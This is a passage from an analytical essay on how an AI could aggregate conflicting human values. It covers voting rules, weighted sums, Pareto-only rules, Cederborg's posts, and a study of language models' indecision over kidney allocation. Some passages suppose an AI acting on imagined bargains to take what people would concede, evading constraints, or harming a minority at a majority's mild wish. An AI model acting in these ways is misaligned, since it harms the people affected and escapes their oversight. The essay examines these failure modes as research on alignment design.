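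It also leaves out the difficult part of bargaining. People readily accept a deal that benefits everyone once somebody notices it, but groups A, B and C have no such deal available. There is a further gap in one of the cases used to develop the instructions, where Hank can earn $1 million by replacing one of his absent neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. The neighbour would surely agree in return for a share of the money, but a bare "yes" doesn't oblige Hank to share it. An AI that acts on an imagined bargain can similarly take what one side would have conceded without giving that side what it would have received.

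### From annotators to extrapolated values

All of these data record what people think now about narrow choices, such as which of two answers is better, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what people would want after learning and reflecting far more. Some of the findings apply to both present and extrapolated views. Any system that learns from a sample of people gives them weights, if only through who is in the sample and how many questions each person answers. Any system that fits one scoring function to a divided population uses some voting rule.

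An AI that could model each person in detail would avoid the losses that come from seeing only pairwise choices. It would know that group A is nearly indifferent between Sparse and Dense without having to infer it from hesitation. But it would still need a common scale for comparing people, and the experiments' scale wouldn't work, because how consistently someone clicks on answers is weak evidence of how much is at stake for her after reflection.

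The limited losses in the four data sets also don't show how much could be lost in decisions about the whole future. The paper on those data proves that a random dictator can lose nearly all the available welfare when a small group has a very strong preference that most people mildly oppose, though the researchers didn't find that pattern in their data. People choosing between two recipients of donated food can't ask for anything like the punishments that Cederborg's fanatics want, but a superintelligence could offer such options. Surveys of present opinion also can't show whether extrapolation would leave more such fanatics or fewer.

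Random selection is much easier to accept in these systems than in a single large decision because it is repeated many times. A model that draws a different annotator for each of a million questions gives every sizeable group roughly its share, and developers can retrain it if people dislike the results. A system that draws only once to decide how to use the land gives one group everything. Developers also couldn't check that system's predictions against held-out choices, because nobody can yet observe what people would want after the kind of reflection Yudkowsky has in mind.

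## When is it better to leave a conflict unsettled?

It may be better for an AI to leave a value conflict unsettled for a while when the decision would be hard to undo and nobody can check whether the AI has understood people's values correctly. A town, for example, is hard to remove once it has been built, whereas developers can retrain a language model if people dislike its answers.

### Values without a common measure

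A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the things people value. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that there isn't always one, because liberty, equality, mercy, loyalty and other basic values are often *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be ranked on a single scale.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this argument to AI. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely, and better data won't help because there are no correct weights to discover. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Developers can assign weights to these values, but Spizzirri thinks any weights would arbitrarily suppress a real conflict. Written principles have the same problem, since an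 instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

Incommensurable options are different from tied ones. If a wilderness and a town were exactly tied, slightly better drains would make the town the better choice. If they are incommensurable, slightly better drains improve the town without making it better than the wilderness. An AI that switched freely between options it couldn't rank could therefore do damage. It might replace a town that has good drains with wilderness, and later replace the wilderness with a town that has bad drains. Neither switch is a change for the worse, but the final town is worse than the original. The AI would need a further rule, such as never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

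Incommensurability less clearly favours restraint. Spizzirri himself points out that keeping a list of Pareto efficient options only postpones the choice. To act, the AI must pick one by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily, or asking people every time, which he thinks would not scale. In the land example, the list contains all three uses, so it doesn't narrow the choice. He prefers a specification that stays open to revision, but an AI with one still has to choose whenever it acts. And if wilderness and homes have no common measure, leaving the land wild is no better supported than building on it.

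A forced answer can also hide an arbitrary choice. A result of 45 to 44 for Wild looks like a finding, although a slight change in the weights would reverse it. Leaving the question open keeps the disagreement visible. But an AI could also keep it visible without delaying the decision, by publishing the margin and the weights that would have changed the result.

### What waiting gains, and who pays for it

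Restraint is easier to justify when the AI expects to learn something. Suppose A's weight is 44% and B's is 36%, so that Dense beats Wild by 45 to 44. The AI is unsure how well Dense would suit group C, whose true score for it is equally likely to be 25 or 65. Dense's true total is therefore either 41 or 49. A town is permanent, but the AI can still build on wild land later. If it waits until it knows C's score, it can keep the land wild if the score is 25 and build if it is 65. The expected total from then on is 46.5, compared with 45 if it builds immediately.

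While the AI waits, the land stays wild and scores 44. If the benefits of each use build up evenly over a fixed period, waiting is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 60% of that period.

But waiting doesn't affect the groups equally. If the AI waits for half the period, the expected total rises only from 45 to 45.25, while A's expected score rises from 0 to 75 and B's falls from 100 to 25. The calculation also relies on the weights and scales that a designer might have hoped to avoid by waiting.

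The designer can't treat the AI's inaction as neutral, because it favours whoever likes the default. If nobody else builds on the land, group A gets its favourite use without having to persuade anyone. Group A also has a reason to keep finding new questions for the AI to study.

Some choices are also available only for a limited time. If group C needed somewhere to live after a flood, permission to settle would be worth much less once its members had moved elsewhere, so waiting for agreement would amount to refusing.

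### Indecision over a kidney

A donated kidney also has to go to somebody soon. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models choose between two patients who need the same kidney. They described each patient by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependent children. Nine of the 14 cases varied only one of these, and the other five involved trade-offs. Each model went through all 14 cases 60 times.

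People went against the majority's choice in 17.31% of their answers. For eight models, the figure ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. The models' answers were much more uniform, but this isn't good evidence about hesitation, because the human figure comes from many individuals, each of whom may have been quite sure, while each model's figure comes from running that model repeatedly.

A second experiment tested hesitation more directly by offering a coin flip as a third option. People used it in all kinds of cases, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. The models also seldom chose indecisive statements offered in place of the coin flip, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information".

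Further training made models flip the coin more often, but frequently in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four openly available models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people who were allowed to flip a coin instead of choosing. After training, the most accurate model predicted 66% of the same people's other decisions, up from 45%. But more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

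The models in the study usually agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect, but in cases designed to divide people, they often confidently chose the patient most people had not. This points to a practical difficulty with restraint, since an AI can hold back on contested questions only if it recognises them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The coin flip also shows that someone can refuse to rank two options and still act. Participants were told that a patient who missed out would probably die within a year. Someone who couldn't decide which patient deserved the kidney more could still make sure that one of them got it.

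### Acting only on Pareto improvements

A stricter form of restraint would let the AI act only when its action is a Pareto improvement on some baseline. This is attractive because nobody could complain of being sacrificed for others. If the baseline is the present state and the land is now wild, the AI could not change the land, because A would lose. It might be able to do so as part of a larger package of decisions, if B could offer A something elsewhere that A valued more.

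*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, January 2025) discusses a proposal to amend the parliamentary version of Yudkowsky's plan so that delegates could vote only for Pareto improvements, which leave no one worse off. Cederborg thinks this rule would permit nothing for a population of billions, because anything a powerful AI did would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing.

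He illustrates this with two people. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no such AI than have the world's future determined by one that neglects this duty. Dave is a heretic by Bob's standards and refuses to be punished. If the baseline is a world without the AI, an AI that spares Dave is worse for Bob, and one that punishes Dave is worse for Dave. Adding more options doesn't help, because every option either includes the punishment or doesn't.

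One commenter replied that people like Bob could be compensated. In their example, nine heretics and one fanatic have 20 cakes to share. The fanatic gains one unit for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 cakes and the heretics get one each, he is two units better off and everybody benefits.

The example also shows how the rule rewards hostility. If the group hands out all 20 cakes, the fanatic must get at least 10, although an equal share would be 2. If he minded the heretics' cakes twice as much, he would have to get more than 13. Cederborg's Bob is an extreme case because no compensation would be enough for him.

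Such people may be very rare, but the rule gives everyone a veto. If one person in a billion held an uncompromising demand like Bob's, the chance of finding nobody like him among eight billion people would be about 0.03%. Extrapolation might change most of these people's minds, but it would have to change all of them to remove the problem. The same commenter mentioned a survey in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up, so the survey is weak evidence of how many would refuse every offer.

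Bob objects to the existence of an unethical AI, so it might help to change the baseline to an AI that exists but does nothing. The baseline would then already include the harm to Bob, whatever the AI did next. Cederborg responds with a second Bob, who thinks a permanently inactive AI isn't in charge of anything and objects only once it acts. This view is consistent, and someone among billions of people might hold it. But inaction never makes anyone worse off than this baseline, so the AI always has at least one acceptable option. The Pareto-only proposal therefore seems coherent here, although Cederborg calls it incoherent, but it is likely to produce an AI that never does anything.

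A designer could ignore demands like Bob's. Economists usually do this without saying so. For example, they might call a reform a Pareto improvement even though some people would hate to see heretics live more comfortably. This is sensible, but the designer then has to decide whose losses count, and the rule appealed to people largely because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

### A say over what the AI wants for each person

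In the January 2025 post, Cederborg makes the larger claim that several quite different AI targets share the same fault, and he starts with majority rule. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, any Condorcet method would lead the AI to do so. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war over it, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

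Adding up utilities can give control to a single person, even when everyone's scores are scaled to have equal variance. If someone gives one of N options the maximum score and every other option the minimum, the standard deviation of their scores is about 1/√N. Scaling to a variance of 1 therefore widens the gap between their favourite and everything else to about √N. If other people's scores are spread evenly, the gap between their best and worst options is only about 3.5 on the same scale. Eight billion people who all thought this person's favourite was the worst possible outcome would therefore lose if there were more than about 8 × 10²⁰ options. A superintelligence could easily distinguish more ways than that to arrange the world.

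Equal range would give this person no more influence than anyone else, and it would also stop a majority that barely cared. A better choice of scale therefore solves both cases, but it would not protect a minority from a larger group that cared just as much about hurting it.

The parliament has a similar problem. The imaginary lottery gives hostile people leverage, but without it any solid majority can do what it likes.

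Cederborg concludes that the underlying problem in each case is that an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve, has almost no influence over what the AI will want for Steve. He expects a clever AI to find ways around most other constraints, so he thinks this influence matters more than the details of the procedure. He compares a group's members to a person's cells. Someone who wants to be uploaded to a computer might be content for all his cells to die, and an AI that understood his wishes perfectly would let them. Likewise, an AI could carry out a group's wishes perfectly and still be terrible for the people in it.

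He also argues that an AI that does what a group wants can't give each person this kind of say. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everybody else wants the AI to change him so that he doesn't. Everyone, including Dave, feels equally strongly, and they disagree about nothing else. An AI that follows the group's wishes would change Dave, even though giving him a real say over wishes about himself would mean leaving him alone.

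The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but some procedures that serve many people would still protect Dave. For instance, under Nash bargaining with Dave's present self as the fallback, changing him would make him worse off, so the bargain would leave him as he is. Cederborg might reply that such an AI doesn't really do what the group wants. That would mainly be a disagreement about how to describe the AI, since Dave would be safe either way.

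Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes counting a preference about a person only if it is benevolent or that person welcomes it. This would protect the 49% from the majority, and Dave from people who merely dislike the noise. But it wouldn't protect Dave from people who worried about his joints, since they would be concerned for his well-being. It could also fail to protect a heretic from a fanatic who sincerely believes that suffering will save the heretic's soul. Requiring the affected person's approval in every case would close these gaps, but the AI would then have to ignore a family's wish to get a confused relative to hospital if the relative objected.

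The remedy could also block many ordinary decisions. People who want a violent man locked up or a rich man taxed have preferences about him that he may well reject. They could describe these as wishes about public safety or public services, but fanatics could describe their own wishes in similar terms. In the kidney case, each patient could reject other people's preference that she go without, which might leave the AI no permissible reason to choose either of them.

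Cederborg presents this kind of say as necessary but not sufficient for safety. It can't be a complete procedure, because it would not tell the AI how to use the land even if nobody's preferences were hostile. He is probably right that people need some protection that the rest of the population can't vote or bargain away. A short list of protected interests seems easier to apply than a test of whom each preference is about.

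### Designs between restraint and forced resolution

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. This is a reasonable precaution when the AI might have misunderstood people, but a low enough threshold for prevention can settle the whole conflict. Suppose each group votes to rule out only the use it ranks last:

| Share of votes needed to rule out a use | Uses ruled out | Uses left |
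|---|---|---|
| More than 55% | None | Wild, Sparse, Dense |
| More than 45%, up to 55% | Wild | Sparse, Dense |
| More than 0%, up to 45% | Wild, Dense | Sparse |

At the lowest threshold, Sparse wins by elimination, although it has the lowest weighted sum of the three. The designer would have made that choice by setting the threshold, and would also have to decide what counts as prevention. If settlers were already arriving, keeping the land wild would require the AI to stop them, and group B could describe stopping them as the action that needs strong support.

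Dividing the land avoids a single winner. If each group controlled a share of the land equal to its weight, A's score would be 47, provided that its score depended only on how much land was in each use. But if A valued wilderness only when it covered at least half the tract, its 45% share would be worthless to it, and its score would drop to 2. A random dictator for the whole tract would still give A an expected score of 47. Division therefore works well for money, much less well for forests or rivers that lose their value when split, and not at all for the climate, which everyone shares.

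The AI could also try reversible options first, such as allowing sparse settlement on short leases and seeing how the groups liked it. This would give B and C something in the meantime, and the AI would probably learn more than it would by waiting. But the arrangement would become harder to reverse as families built schools and buried relatives there. A strict preference for reversible options would also favour group A, because wild land is the easiest to convert to another use later.

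Another way to leave conflicts unsettled is to build an AI that follows instructions and let people argue about what to tell it. A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post considered this safer and more likely than an AI that pursues humanity's values directly. This approach would keep people involved, but whoever gave the instructions would settle the conflicts. Cederborg replied that such a system might be only a first step, since people could later use it to build an AI that acts on everyone's behalf.

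Finally, the AI could hold back at first and use a forced rule only when delay becomes harmful. Groups A and B would disagree about when that was, so it would be better to set a deadline in advance. But the outcome under the forced rule would then be the disagreement point for any earlier negotiations. A could refuse every compromise and wait if the rule were a weighted sum that would select Wild, and B could do the same if it were an instant runoff that would select Dense. A designer therefore has to choose the rule as carefully as if the AI were going to use it immediately.
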